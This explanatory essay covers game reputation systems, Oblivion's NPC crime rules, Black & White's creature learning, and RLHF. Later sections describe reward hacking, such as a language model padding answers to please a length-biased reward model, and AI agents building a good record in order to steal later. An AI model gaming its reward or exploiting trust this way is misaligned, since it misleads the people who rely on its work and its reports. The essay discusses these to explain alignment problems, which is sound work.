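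The administrators of RetroMUD, a text-based world, tried to track more of their players' behaviour by limiting what players could do. Players could use preset gestures or type their own, such as "laughs like a hyena". Michael Tresca, an administrator, told MUD-Dev that free-form gestures were great for role-playing but "horrible" for moral judgement, because players used them to avoid the gestures that counted. The administrators removed free-form gestures and planned to score actions against seven sins and seven virtues. Slapping someone would count as wrath, eating a lot as gluttony and picking up gold as greed. A language model could now interpret many typed gestures, so designers might not need to remove them, though players could then look for wording that the model misreads.

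Schubert saw no real alternative to having players judge each other, but expected them to cheat together. Friends could inflate each other's scores, and enemies could ruin an innocent player's reputation. Koster (2006) adds in *Rep systems* that a program can't easily identify inflated scores. If every member of a guild (a players' club) gives its leader top marks each day, they may be cheating, or they may admire their leader.

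Ratings can fail even without a conspiracy. Koster observed that when people give up almost nothing to rate someone, most give the maximum, so everyone soon has a perfect rating and anything lower becomes an insult. A reader who had run a pet-shop forum replied that it turned good ratings into points members could donate to animal shelters, so people accused anyone who rated them badly of stealing food from pets. Helpful answers there often got low ratings because they weren't what the person asking wanted to hear.

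The designers suggested several defences:

- Accept ratings only after a real transaction, such as a sale. This makes false ratings more expensive, but it leaves out a lot of bad behaviour, such as abuse in the street.
- Count only ratings from people the user already trusts, or from people they trust. A thousand fake accounts then have no effect unless someone in that circle vouches for one. But a newcomer who knows nobody sees no ratings at all, and newcomers need them most.
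- Choose the judges. A small text game called AmberMUSH asked a random panel of five players to vote on who deserved promotion, so having many friends gave a candidate little advantage. The player who described it warned that it would be useless in a game where most players don't know each other.

Gossip may be enough in small game worlds. One participant on the MUD-Dev mailing list said that in games with up to a few hundred players, gossip warned people about antisocial players better than any mechanical system did, but he or she didn't know whether it would work with thousands. Koster thought that groups of 150 or fewer who mostly play together hardly need a coded reputation system, because they expect to meet again. Strangers need one most, but ratings are also easiest to fake among strangers.

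### The price of a new name

All these systems work less well when players can abandon a bad reputation. Wes Connell, another contributor to MUD-Dev, proposed that new characters start off slightly good, lose that standing quickly if they misbehave and regain it slowly, much as trust works in real life. But a disgraced player who faces months of repairing a reputation can instead create a new character and be slightly good again in minutes, and harsher penalties make this more attractive.

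Koster claimed it had been mathematically proven that systems based on negative feedback "always spiral into chaos" for this reason. When a reader asked for the proof, Koster tentatively attributed it to the economist Toshio Yamagishi. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) reaches a less drastic conclusion, that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations.

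Here is an invented example. A trader can cheat a customer once and gain 30 gold, then return under a new name. If people treat newcomers as well as everyone else, the trader loses nothing by changing names and can cheat for ever. Now suppose customers are wary of newcomers, who earn 4 gold less than an established trader on each of their first eight deals. A new name then costs

8 × 4 = 32 gold,

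which is more than the 30 gold from cheating. (This ignores the small complication that people usually value money now more than money later.) In general, if *g* is the gain from cheating, *d* the loss per deal from being new and *n* the number of deals before people trust a newcomer, cheating doesn't pay when *nd* > *g*.

An honest newcomer also loses 32 gold. The charge can't be limited to cheats, which would be fairer, because a cheat with a new name looks exactly like any other newcomer. Friedman and Resnick modeled a large population whose members meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable arrangement in this model can produce significantly more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues.

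If nobody ever cheated by accident, established members could welcome newcomers and threaten to stop welcoming them as soon as anyone cheated. That threat might keep everyone honest, so the established members would never have to carry it out. But in a large population with even rare mistakes, someone is always cheating, so established members would keep punishing newcomers.

A game can instead charge an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but excludes those who can't afford it. It can also give each person one free identity that they can't replace, if someone can check who has already received one. Another of Koster's readers pointed out that a character that takes months to develop works a bit like a fee. Koster replied that troublemakers don't necessarily spend time developing their characters. Sanderson found the same problem at Simutronics, where players used "throwaway" characters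 to steal weapons, then passed the weapons through friends to their main characters.

### A player jury and a hidden score

*League of Legends*, a free online battle game, used juries of players on a much larger scale than AmberMUSH. In 2011 its developer, Riot Games, launched the Tribunal, where experienced players read the chat logs and match records of frequently reported players, then voted to punish or pardon them. A player's enemies could still file false reports, but to get the player punished they also had to convince strangers who could see the evidence.

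At first, Riot paid voters a little in-game currency when they agreed with the majority. This gave people who only wanted the currency a reason to guess how others would vote. If most cases ended in punishment, they could press "punish" every time without reading anything. Riot later dropped the payment.

Riot also reported a benefit from explaining its decisions. About half of punished players avoided another punishment in the following months when Riot told them only the type of offence, compared with about 65% when it also showed them the Tribunal's judgement and the offending chat. This suggests that explanations can help people improve, although some players who seemed to have reformed may have moved to new accounts, which were free. The Tribunal was slow, however, and Riot closed it in 2014. The automated system that followed in 2015 could punish players within about 15 minutes of a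 match.

In 2017, Valve introduced a system called Trust Factor to its shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. It estimates how trustworthy each player is and tends to match people who have similar scores. Valve named some of the evidence it uses, including time spent in the game, time spent in other games on the same account, and how often other players report someone for cheating. But it keeps the formula secret and doesn't show players their scores.

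A published guide can reveal how a single-player game's hidden score works. Trust Factor is harder to work out because it combines many kinds of evidence and Valve can change how it uses them. Years of ordinary play are also harder to fake than a good deed. But the system disadvantages some honest newcomers because their accounts have little history, much as Friedman and Resnick's theory predicts. Players with low scores also can't find out what they did wrong or whether false reports lowered their scores.

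False or mistaken reports were a problem. In 2018, Valve programmer John McDonald said that experienced players who reviewed recordings of suspected cheaters convicted only 15–30% of those reported by other players, but 80–95% of those picked by Valve's machine-learning system. Many of the players' reports were presumably sincere, since a very good opponent can look like a cheat. But a system that treated every report as proof would have punished far more innocent people than guilty ones.

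### Reputation systems for AI agents

AI agents that buy services from each other or share information also need to decide whom to trust. In August 2025, developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The standard gives each agent an identity, lets the agent's clients leave feedback, and provides a place to record independent checks of the agent's work. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, used a simpler system like Reddit's, in which agents voted on each other's posts and accumulated karma.

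On Moltbook, nothing prevented someone from registering huge numbers of agents with a short program. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. On ERC-8004, registering costs a transaction fee, which is a weak form of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. A fee of a few cents won't deter anyone from a fraud that could earn hundreds of dollars.

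This makes collusion easy. An owner with 88 agents can have 87 of them praise the other one, without persuading any friends to help. The ERC-8004 proposal acknowledges that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation. It makes the feedback public and leaves other services to decide which reviewers to believe. This is similar to the MUD-Dev designers' idea of trusted circles and has the same difficulty with newcomers. Moltbook's karma counted votes without comparable protection.

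The first version of ERC-8004 did more to prevent false reports. A client could leave feedback only if the agent had authorised it when accepting a job, so a rival couldn't flood the agent with complaints from strangers. But a dishonest agent could authorise its own fake clients and avoid authorising anyone it planned to cheat. *Ultima Online* let victims decide whether to report a murder, so they could report murders the killer wanted to hide, but people could also fake their own murders.

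The hardest of these attacks to stop may be building a good reputation in order to exploit it later, because every entry in the record can be true. Suppose an agent honestly completes 200 small jobs for $1 each, and a client then gives it access to an account containing $50,000. If the agent's owner expects to earn another $2,000 from honest work, stealing the money pays 25 times as much. The 200 good reviews are strong evidence that the agent can do small jobs, but weak evidence about what its owner will do with a large sum. Koster had described the same plan in online games, where players could farm a good reputation and then "blow it on a big bad action".

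AI agents also raise a version of this problem that human players mostly don't. An owner can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name and reputation, so a client may be hiring a different system from the one that earned the good record. Conversely, a hundred agents with separate names may run on the same model and share the same fault. A complaint against one should then count as a warning about the others, but a registry that tracks only names would not show the connection.

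Independent checks of finished work can catch fraud that reviews miss, if the agent doesn't control the checker. The client could also set a spending limit of $20 a job on the $50,000 account. Like Trammel's ban on attacks, the limit would still work if the agent's reputation were fake.

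## What happened when game characters were free to break the law?

The thieves and murderers in *Ultima Online* were human players, but in the single-player game *Oblivion* (2006), NPCs could also commit unscripted crimes. The developer, Bethesda, called the system that controlled these NPCs Radiant AI. Designers gave each character a daily schedule, some needs and a few numbers for temperament, and the program determined what the character did next.

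Characters in *Morrowind*, the game before *Oblivion* in the Elder Scrolls series, did little more than walk set routes. The Escapist's *Oblivion NPCs Brought Their World to Life* gives the example of a man who walks back and forth near his house and never goes in. Before *Oblivion*'s release, a developer named Carter said in GameBanshee's *The Elder Scrolls IV* that all of the new game's more than 1,000 NPCs would have 24-hour schedules for activities such as sleeping, eating and working. Todd Howard of Bethesda said that designers could give characters goals and the system would let the characters "think on their own".

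### The numbers behind a character

Bethesda's editing program shows the numbers that shape each character's behaviour. The editor guide *AI Button*, from the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki, and UESPWiki's *Oblivion:Disposition* explain the main ones.

| Trait | What it controls | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Respect for the law | At low values, the character steals what it needs. At 100, it reports crimes even with no guard present. |
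| Aggression | Starting fights | The character attacks anyone it likes less than this number. At 5 or below, it never starts a fight. |
| Disposition | Liking for another character or the player | Usually between 0 and 100, with a separate value for each pair. |
| Confidence | Standing firm in a fight | At 0 the character always flees, and at 100 it never does. |

The guide to the editor says that characters steal if their responsibility is below 30, while UESPWiki's *Oblivion:Responsibility* says 30 or less. A vineyard worker called Shameer has a responsibility of exactly 30, and PC Gamer's *The king of Elder Scrolls meme videos wishes Bethesda still made NPCs* gives a first-hand account of him stealing a colleague's lunch, which supports the wiki's threshold.

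Merchants with a Responsibility score below 30 also buy stolen goods, and characters with low scores like players with high infamy. These traits don't always go together in real people. Someone might never steal but also never inform on a neighbour. Because one score controls them all, a designer who wants a merchant to buy stolen jewellery has to create one who will also steal bread when hungry.

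### City-Swimmer's lunch

City-Swimmer teaches sneaking in the town of Bravil. According to UESPWiki's *City-Swimmer*, she leaves home at 10 in the morning and gets hungry at noon and again at 6 in the evening, but she carries only a key and a bit of gold. Because her responsibility is only 5, she steals food from people walking past.

If nobody notices the theft, the thief eats and goes on wandering around town. If somebody does, the outcome depends partly on the witness's responsibility score. Casas-Roma and colleagues explain that characters with low scores don't care about the crime, while those with high scores call the guards or confront the thief.

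A guard then demands a fine, which for pickpocketing is 25 gold if NPCs pay the same as players. A player who can't pay goes to jail, but according to UESPWiki, NPCs can only pay or resist arrest, and the guards kill those who resist. Looper's *The Hidden Story Line You Missed In The Elder Scrolls IV* describes City-Swimmer running from the guards for several minutes, sometimes hiding in the chapel, before they corner her in her apartment and kill her. A player who commits murder can pay 1,000 gold or spend ten days in jail.

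The punishment can't deter City-Swimmer either. Fines discourage players because players can think about them before stealing. Her rule checks whether she needs food and whether her responsibility is low enough, but apparently not what will happen if a guard sees her. She also can't learn from a narrow escape, as a trained character might, because her responsibility never changes.

Problems like this are easy to miss in testing. Suppose guards catch her in 5% of her thefts and she can never pay the fine. (The 5% is invented.) She steals twice a day, so a tester who watches her for one day has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Her chance of surviving for 30 days is

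0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty.

### The dead skooma merchant

Bethesda's developers found some of these problems before release. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* quotes one of them, Emil Pagliarulo, on a quest involving a shady merchant who sold skooma, an addictive drug. During testing, the player would arrive to find the merchant dead, because addicts from the local skooma den had run out and killed him to get more.

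An accident Carter described to GameBanshee shows more clearly how such things happened. While preparing a demonstration, Carter changed a general rule about when people in a town should look for lunch. Everybody then went to the same cheap tavern, which had enough food for only a few of them. One "shifty character" began picking the other customers' pockets before they could eat. The new rule had made food scarce, which led a character who might have bought lunch to steal, even though Carter hadn't changed anyone's respect for the law.

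Pagliarulo said the developers had to "consciously tone down" what NPCs did, because unexpected behaviour was sometimes funny and sometimes broke quests. According to The Escapist, programmer Steve Meister confirmed that they had to stop some NPCs from attacking each other.

### How much of this is in the game?

Players can check these stories only against the game Bethesda sold, not the version the developers tested. Carter's story holds up well, because hungry characters in the released game do steal food. The Escapist's writer watched a man crouch in plain view and pick someone's pocket, then saw a guard kill him with a sword. Players can also leave a poisoned apple in a public place and wait for a hungry passer-by to eat it.

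The skooma story is harder to confirm. The editor's guide describes characters who steal to meet a need and characters who attack people they dislike, but it doesn't mention a rule for killing someone to get an item. The addicts may have tried to rob the merchant and killed him in the fight that followed, or Bethesda may have removed the rule that caused the killings. Fans have found cut and unfinished material about skooma in the game, including a faction for addicts. This suggests that Bethesda had planned more for the addicts to do, but it isn't evidence that they killed anyone.

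Other famous stories have even less support. In one, a gardener without a rake murders another character to take theirs. In another, a hungry guard leaves his post to find food, the other guards follow him, and the townspeople start looting. The Escapist repeats both but advises readers to be skeptical of some of these tales.

Players have also found behaviour that the written rules don't explain. According to UESPWiki, characters with low responsibility shouldn't report crimes. But one player created a test character with a responsibility of 0 and a disposition of 100 towards the player, hit it with a weak spell, and still got a 40-gold fine.

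Crime seems uncommon in ordinary play. GamesBeat's critic played for more than 200 hours and could recall only one strange incident, a fight to the death between two archers. PC Gamer's writer first saw an NPC steal in the remastered version, released nearly two decades after the original.

The schedules, needs and unscripted thefts that Bethesda advertised do exist, but saying that the characters "think on their own" was generous. Their behavior often comes down to a comparison between two numbers, and Bacon_, who makes popular videos of NPCs misbehaving in *Oblivion*, told PC Gamer that it is usually possible to pinpoint exactly why they do what they do.

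### Sensible rules with a bad result

Some of the mishaps in Bacon_'s videos come from mistakes in the data. Rimalus Bruiant kills the family dog just after his wife says how much she loves dogs. His aggression is 50 and hers is 5, and somebody at Bethesda forgot to add him to the family's faction. Ohtimbar, a member of the Fighters Guild, steals food from an inn while complaining about the town's harsh fines. His responsibility is 0, which Bacon_ thinks was probably an accident. A careful check of the data could have caught both problems.

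City-Swimmer's death doesn't require a mistake of that kind. A low score suits a teacher of sneaking who can tell the player how to find the Thieves Guild. It is reasonable for people to get hungry at lunchtime, for dishonest people to steal when they have no food, for guards to punish thieves, and even for resisting arrest to be a serious crime. But when a character has no food, too little gold and no option of going to jail, these rules together lead guards to kill the character over a stolen lunch.

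A designer couldn't see this danger from City-Swimmer's traits alone, because it also depends on the food available, her money, who is nearby and what guards do with people who can't pay. Different designers may have worked on each of these.

The player's progress can also make a safe character dangerous. Ontus Vanin has slightly higher aggression than most NPCs and dislikes members of the Mages Guild, especially senior ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that his aggression is 20, his disposition towards the player starts at 45, and each promotion in the guild lowers it by 5. He leaves the player alone until the sixth promotion, which lowers his disposition to 15, below his aggression, and then he attacks. Bacon_ says Vanin will probably attack a player who reaches the top rank without making an effort to win him over.

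Bethesda wanted towns where people lived plausible lives and players could still complete the quests. It specified schedules, traits and punishments that each made sense for that purpose, but it had no metric for whether the town as a whole worked, so the developers had to play the game to find out.

### Making characters safer

One remedy was to make some characters impossible to kill. In *Morrowind*, players could kill people who were crucial to the story. They then saw a message that "the thread of prophecy is severed" and that they could reload or continue in a doomed world. In *Oblivion*, many crucial characters only fall unconscious and then get up again. This keeps the story going, but a reviewer on Backloggd, a site where players discuss games, complains that players can no longer tell when the simulation's rules apply. Making characters unkillable also doesn't stop them from committing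 crimes. If City-Swimmer couldn't die, she could steal food, lose a fight with the guards, and then get up and steal again.

Scripts give designers more control over particular scenes. In the quest The Elven Maiden, a script lets a guard send an NPC to jail. A general rule that did the same could have saved City-Swimmer, but Bethesda wrote the script only for that quest. Scripts work best for situations that designers have thought of, and Radiant AI was supposed to reduce the need for them.

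Players can protect City-Swimmer by leaving food near her or by bribing her, which gives her money for fines. Fans eventually changed her schedule in an unofficial patch so that she eats at home. She still has the same low respect for the law, but no longer has a reason to break it. The patch keeps her alive, but it also makes a character who is supposed to be a thief behave much like everyone else.

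In its later games, Bethesda mostly took away NPCs' freedom to steal. The editor for *Fallout 3*, released two years after *Oblivion*, still lists a responsibility setting, but GECK Wiki's *AI Data Tab* marks it "Not used". In *Skyrim* (2011), responsibility returned under the name "Morality". PC Gamer reports that it runs from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 100, that disposition runs from −4 to 4, and that NPCs seem incapable of spontaneous crime.

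The coarser scales are easier to understand. According to CreationKit Wiki's *AI Data Tab*, a *Skyrim* character at aggression level 1 attacks enemies on sight, one at level 2 also attacks neutral people, and one at level 3 attacks anybody. A designer can therefore predict that a level 1 shopkeeper won't attack neutral customers. In *Oblivion*, a shopkeeper with an aggression of 37 might attack some of them and not others, and the designer would have to look up how much the shopkeeper liked each one. *Skyrim*'s designers gave up the ability to make one character slightly more short-tempered than another.

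### Did Skyrim have less AI or less trouble?

In FRVR's *Elder Scrolls designer explains that Radiant AI is an “enormous” investment* (2025), *Skyrim*'s lead designer, Bruce Nesmith, argues that the game's Radiant AI was deeper than *Oblivion*'s, and that players noticed it less because it worked more smoothly. If the player drops an item, for example, NPCs may fight to the death over it, ask to keep it, or sell it to a shopkeeper. During a fight, an enemy may run to a treasure chest and take a better weapon from it before the player can.

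Nesmith explained the method in PC Gamer's *Skyrim's version of Radiant AI was developed from a drawing*. The program detects about 30 kinds of event, such as the player picking up an item, stealing one or entering a new place. When an event happens, it checks a list of possible quests and starts one if the conditions are met. In an early example, a dead person's relative came after the killer. Howard liked the idea but wanted examples that didn't involve killing.

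Nesmith and the players may both be right, because they describe different kinds of behaviour. *Skyrim*'s characters can react to the player in more ways, but they seem to have fewer ways of getting into trouble by themselves. Reactions are also easier to test. A designer can drop a sword in the street and see who wants it, but might have to follow City-Swimmer for weeks to find out what her hunger will lead to.

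### Paying for acting out of character

*Crusader Kings III* (2020), a strategy game in which the player controls a medieval ruler, lets characters act against their traits but penalizes them with stress. Medvedev, a game designer, explains that a kind ruler gains stress from murdering someone, and an honest one from lying. The ruler has a mental breakdown at each of three critical stress levels. A breakdown may waste resources or leave the ruler with a harmful new trait, and at the highest level the ruler may die of a heart attack.

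Responsibility in *Oblivion* sets a fixed threshold for stealing. According to UESPWiki, a hungry character with no food will steal if its responsibility is 30 but not if it is 31, however long it has gone without eating. Stress, by contrast, builds up, so an honest king can tell one lie to prevent a war but will eventually break down if he lies every week. A designer doesn't have to decide in advance which emergencies justify lying, because the player can decide whether a particular lie is worth the stress.

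The stress an act causes depends on the ruler's character and not on the harm done to anyone else. Cruel rulers find murder less stressful than kind ones do, so the rule makes people behave consistently but not necessarily well. Other characters restrain rulers somewhat, since executing people makes their families hate the ruler, and angry vassals may rebel. The threat of a heart attack from stress matters less to a player whose ruler is already old and ill, because the player continues as the heir when the ruler dies.

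Stress works because a player weighs it against what the ruler stands to gain. To use it in *Oblivion*, Bethesda would have needed a rule for comparing an NPC's stress with its hunger. An honest character might then hold out for days before stealing, which would be more believable than never stealing. City-Swimmer, who has few scruples, would probably still steal at noon, and the guards would still kill her if she couldn't pay.

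## What did players teach a creature by rewarding and punishing it?

Bethesda's designers set City-Swimmer's respect for the law by hand, and nothing that happened to her could change it. In *Black & White*, which Lionhead Studios released five years before *Oblivion*, players shaped a character's scruples themselves. The player is a god who can win villagers' worship through love or fear, and who trains a giant creature, such as a cow, a tiger or an ape. The player uses the mouse to stroke the creature as a reward for what it has done, or to slap it as a punishment.

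Richard Evans, who had studied philosophy at Cambridge and later joined DeepMind, designed the creature's mind and wrote the system that grades the player's choices between good and evil. *Morality Play* (Robertson, 2001) describes an early request from the villagers to help a woman find her sick brother. The player can find him, ignore her, kill him and bring her the body, or kill her and take her to him.

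Strokes and slaps carry no such grade. The creature learns from them only what the player likes, so a player who strokes it for eating villagers gets a creature that eats villagers and gradually comes to look demonic.

### Beliefs, desires and opinions

Evans borrowed the structure of the creature's mind from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a person believes there is bread in the kitchen, wants to eat, and so intends to get the bread. Evans used a different technique for each part, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), a student paper that draws on Evans's account of the design.

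The creature's beliefs about particular objects are lists of properties with values. In Wexler's example, the property is how much something obstructs walking, and a fence scores 1.0, a shallow river 0.5 and a rock 0.1.

Its desires come from perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With invented numbers, hunger might be

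hunger = 0.6 × (how empty the stomach is) + 0.3 × (whether food is in sight).

A creature that has a half-empty stomach and can see a cow has a hunger of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If its desire to help the villagers is 0.5, it eats. If the player then teaches it to be less easily tempted, and the weight for seeing food falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its hunger in the same situation is only 0.4 and it goes to help.

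The creature also has opinions about which objects suit which desires, which it stores in decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about an object that leads to a rating. For each desire, the creature picks the object with the best rating. The desire and the object together form an intention, such as eating a particular cow.

Evans built in some of this knowledge and left the creature to learn the rest from experience. The creature knows from the start that eating cures hunger, but not what to eat. It may bite a fence, find that it tastes horrible and isn't filling, and change its decision tree to avoid eating fences.

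Besides stroking and slapping the creature, players taught it through their orders and their example. Wexler says that it took an order as a sign of approval, so if a player kept sending it to attack one type of villager, it might start doing so unprompted. It also copied villagers, other creatures and the player, so a player who threw villagers into the sea and slapped the creature for doing the same was giving it contradictory lessons.

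### Six meals

The program stored each of the creature's actions with the player's reaction, then built a tree of questions from those pairs, according to *Postcard from GDC 2005* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2005). Evans adapted ID3, a method by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan, to find questions that sort the actions into groups with similar feedback. Evans, quoted by Wexler, says the best tree has the lowest entropy, "a measure of how disordered the feedbacks are".

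Here is an invented record of six meals. The player wants the creature to eat animals and leave people alone.

| Meal | What the creature ate | Where | Player's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Villager | Village | Slap |
| 2 | Villager | Village | Slap |
| 3 | Villager | Field | Slap |
| 4 | Cow | Field | Stroke |
| 5 | Cow | Field | Stroke |
| 6 | Sheep | Field | Stroke |

The program can ask whether the meal was a person or an animal, and whether it took place in the village or in a field. (The real game recorded reactions as numbers between −1 and 1, but two kinds of reaction make the arithmetic easier.) If *p* is the share of strokes in a group and *q* the share of slaps, the group's entropy is

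*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*.

A group with equal numbers of strokes and slaps has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one kind of reaction has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the original group minus the average entropy of the groups the question splits it into, weighted by size.

The creature received three strokes and three slaps for the six meals, so *H* starts at 1. Asking about people and animals separates the slaps from the strokes, so no disorder remains and the gain is 1.

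Asking about the place does less well. The two village meals both earned slaps, so their entropy is 0. The four field meals earned one slap and three strokes, which gives an entropy of 0.811. The gain is

1 − (4/6 × 0.811) ≈ 0.459.

ID3 uses the question with the higher gain, so the creature learns to eat animals but not people. With a longer record, ID3 would use further questions to split each group that was still mixed.

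The most useful first question in a decision tree isn't always the one a person would expect. In an example from University of Liverpool lecture slides, a game character decides whether to attack or defend. The information gain is 0.02 for the character's health, 0.171 for being in cover and 0.420 for ammunition, so ID3 puts the question about ammunition first.

### One misplaced stroke

One entry would change if the creature brought wood to the village just before the third meal. The player would be pleased and reach over to stroke it, but by then the creature would have wandered into a field and eaten a farmer. The program would record a stroke for eating a villager in a field.

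| Question | Gain when meal 3 earned a slap | Gain when meal 3 earned a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Person or animal? | 1 | 0.459 |
| Village or field? | 0.459 | 0.918 |

The record now has four strokes and two slaps, with an entropy of 0.918. Splitting it by place separates the two perfectly, because both village meals got slaps and all four field meals got strokes. Splitting it by people leaves a mixed group of two slaps and one stroke. The creature therefore learns that it mustn't eat in the village but can eat anything it finds in a field, including the farmers.

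This rule is wrong, but it fits every entry in the record. It also makes the creature look well trained to a player who mostly watches the village.

The player can correct the mistake, but one slap isn't enough. If the creature eats another farmer and gets a slap, the question about people leads again, by 0.522 to 0.470. But the record for villagers in fields then contains one stroke and one slap, which is inconclusive. The slaps outnumber the stroke only after the creature eats a second farmer and is slapped again.

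The creature could learn the wrong rule even if the player made no mistakes. If the third villager had also been in the village, and the player had correctly slapped the creature, both questions would have had a gain of 1. The record would contain no evidence about villagers in fields, and the creature might learn either rule. Fussell (2012), in *AI*, a lecture for students of game programming, warns that a learned rule may fit all the examples by coincidence. Programmers usually prefer the smallest tree that fits, but these two trees are the same size, with one question each. Fussell also recommends training on about 75% of the examples and testing the tree on the rest, but that wouldn't catch this error because both rules would give the right answer for every meal in the test.

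Wexler reproduces a longer example from Evans, in which the creature attacks nine towns. The player gave −1.0 for each of the four attacks on friendly towns. Feedback for attacking enemy towns ranged from +0.4 for a weakly defended one to −0.4 for a strongly defended one. The resulting decision tree first separates friendly towns from enemy towns, then splits enemy towns by the strength of their defences, which is a sensible way to interpret the player's wishes.

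For enemy towns with medium defences, though, the tree also splits by tribe. The only evidence for this split is that the player gave feedback of +0.2 after an attack on a Greek town and 0.0 after one on an Aztec town. The player may have disliked Greeks, or may just not have bothered to stroke the creature the second time.

### Which action was the slap for?

The misplaced stroke is an example of the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out what a reward or punishment was for. The program attached the player's reaction to whatever the creature had just done. This works if the player reacts at once, but not if the player is looking at another part of the island.

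Even a prompt reaction can have several meanings. If the creature carries a farmer into the village square and eats him in front of his neighbours, and the player slaps it, the player might mean any of these:

- Don't eat people.
- Don't eat in the village.
- Don't eat until you're hungrier than that.
- Don't eat while there is work to do.

The first two lessons belong in the tree for food. The third should lower a weight in the perceptron for hunger, and the fourth should raise the desire to help. A single slap leaves the same record whichever of the four lessons the player meant.

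Evans wanted the creature to learn from a single piece of feedback, although a more cautious design would require more examples. A player who slaps a pet for eating a villager expects it to behave differently the next time, and wouldn't enjoy repeating the lesson a thousand times. But a creature that learns from one example has to guess what the example meant, and its guesses depend on what the designers built in. For instance, it can learn not to eat people only if the program records whether a meal was a person.

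The game gave players some help in making their lessons clear. They could leash the creature to make it pay attention to their demonstrations, so it could tell lessons apart from everything else they did. The creature's appearance also changed, which showed players roughly how the training was going. Robertson suggests that a player whose creature starts breathing fire might consider rewarding it for eating grass.

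The creature's appearance had the same weakness as a karma total, because it combined many kinds of behaviour. A creature that had learned not to eat in the village would look just like one that had learned not to eat people, until it met a farmer outside the village. By then, the player might have a lot of training to undo. Paul McLaughlin, the game's art director, told Robertson, "It can take a lot to pull a creature back from an extreme."

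Researchers who wanted more learning in games acknowledged this kind of trouble. Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau reports on a tutorial in which John Laird and Michael van Lent gave *Black & White* as an example of a new type of game made possible by learning. They also warned that learning gives designers less control and that a character may improve slowly or get stuck.

### From one player to many raters

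Developers of language models have used a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, it has three steps.

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developers collect many of these comparisons.
2. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. It gives each answer a score.
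3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In the second step, if the reward model gives answer A a score of *r*(A) and answer B a score of *r*(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

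A person's choice between two answers is as ambiguous as a slap. Someone asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and the model writes one answer that is correct, polite and long and another that is wrong, curt and short. The rater picks the first. If the correct answers in the collection also tend to be longer, the reward model can predict people's choices quite well by scoring length, just as the creature could predict slaps by checking whether it was in the village. The language model can then raise its score by padding its answers. Credit assignment is hard here too, because a single choice may cover 400 words and doesn't show which sentence persuaded the rater.

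The creature had one teacher and might have six relevant lessons, so a single misplaced stroke could change the rule it learned. A reward model learns from a great many comparisons, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. If 25 people judge the same pair of answers and each independently has a 20% chance of picking the wrong one, the majority will be wrong less than once in 2,000 times. But if most of them are biased toward confident answers, asking more people will only reinforce the wrong rule.

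The creature had a simple version of a reward model. Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau writes that it learned to predict the player's reaction, and Wexler adds that it kept a description of the player's personality to work out what would please the player. The two systems differ more in how they use their predictions. The creature used its tree to choose among the objects around it, and the player could see what it ate and object. A language model in training writes huge numbers of answers that only the reward model scores, so it has many chances to find answers that score well but that a person would not like.

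It is also much harder to see what a reward model has learned. A programmer at Lionhead could have read the creature's decision tree and noticed that its branches depended on fields instead of people. A large neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of weights, and nobody can read a rule from them in the same way.

### Does it help to explain why?

The god in the six-meal example could have prevented the misunderstanding with one sentence, such as "Villagers are people, and I don't want anyone to be eaten," if the creature had been able to use it. A language model can use a sentence like that, so developers can try teaching it reasons as well as verdicts.

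Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic, using older versions of Claude, its language model. Training Claude directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Roughly the same thing happens to a creature slapped only in the village. Training Claude to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training Claude on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training it on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

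These results support explaining the reasons for a rule, but they don't prove that the reasons made the difference, because advice about many people's problems may also cover a wider range of situations than a set of cases written to resemble one test. A creature slapped each time it ate a villager, whether in a field, on a beach or in the village, would have learned the right rule without any explanation.

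Anthropic hasn't solved the problem either. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's team that studies what goes on inside its models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed only that some kinds of training can carry over to very different situations.

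### A pet that reads the player's reasons

In *princi/pal* (2025), players raise a virtual pet, similar to a Tamagotchi, by advising it on moral dilemmas. These range from easy ones, such as whether to pick up trash, to hard ones, such as whether to lie in court for a friend who claims to have been falsely accused. Players explain their reasoning in ordinary language, and an AI system uses it to update the pet's personality and moral statistics. The pet eventually grows into one of 16 adult forms and starts resolving dilemmas by itself.

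A player who gives a written reason can settle questions that a slap leaves open. "Don't lie, because an innocent person could go to prison if witnesses can't be trusted" gives the pet a reason it can apply outside the courtroom. If the player instead writes "Don't lie, because you might get caught," the rule is the same, but a pet that learned from the reason might lie whenever it thought it wouldn't be caught.

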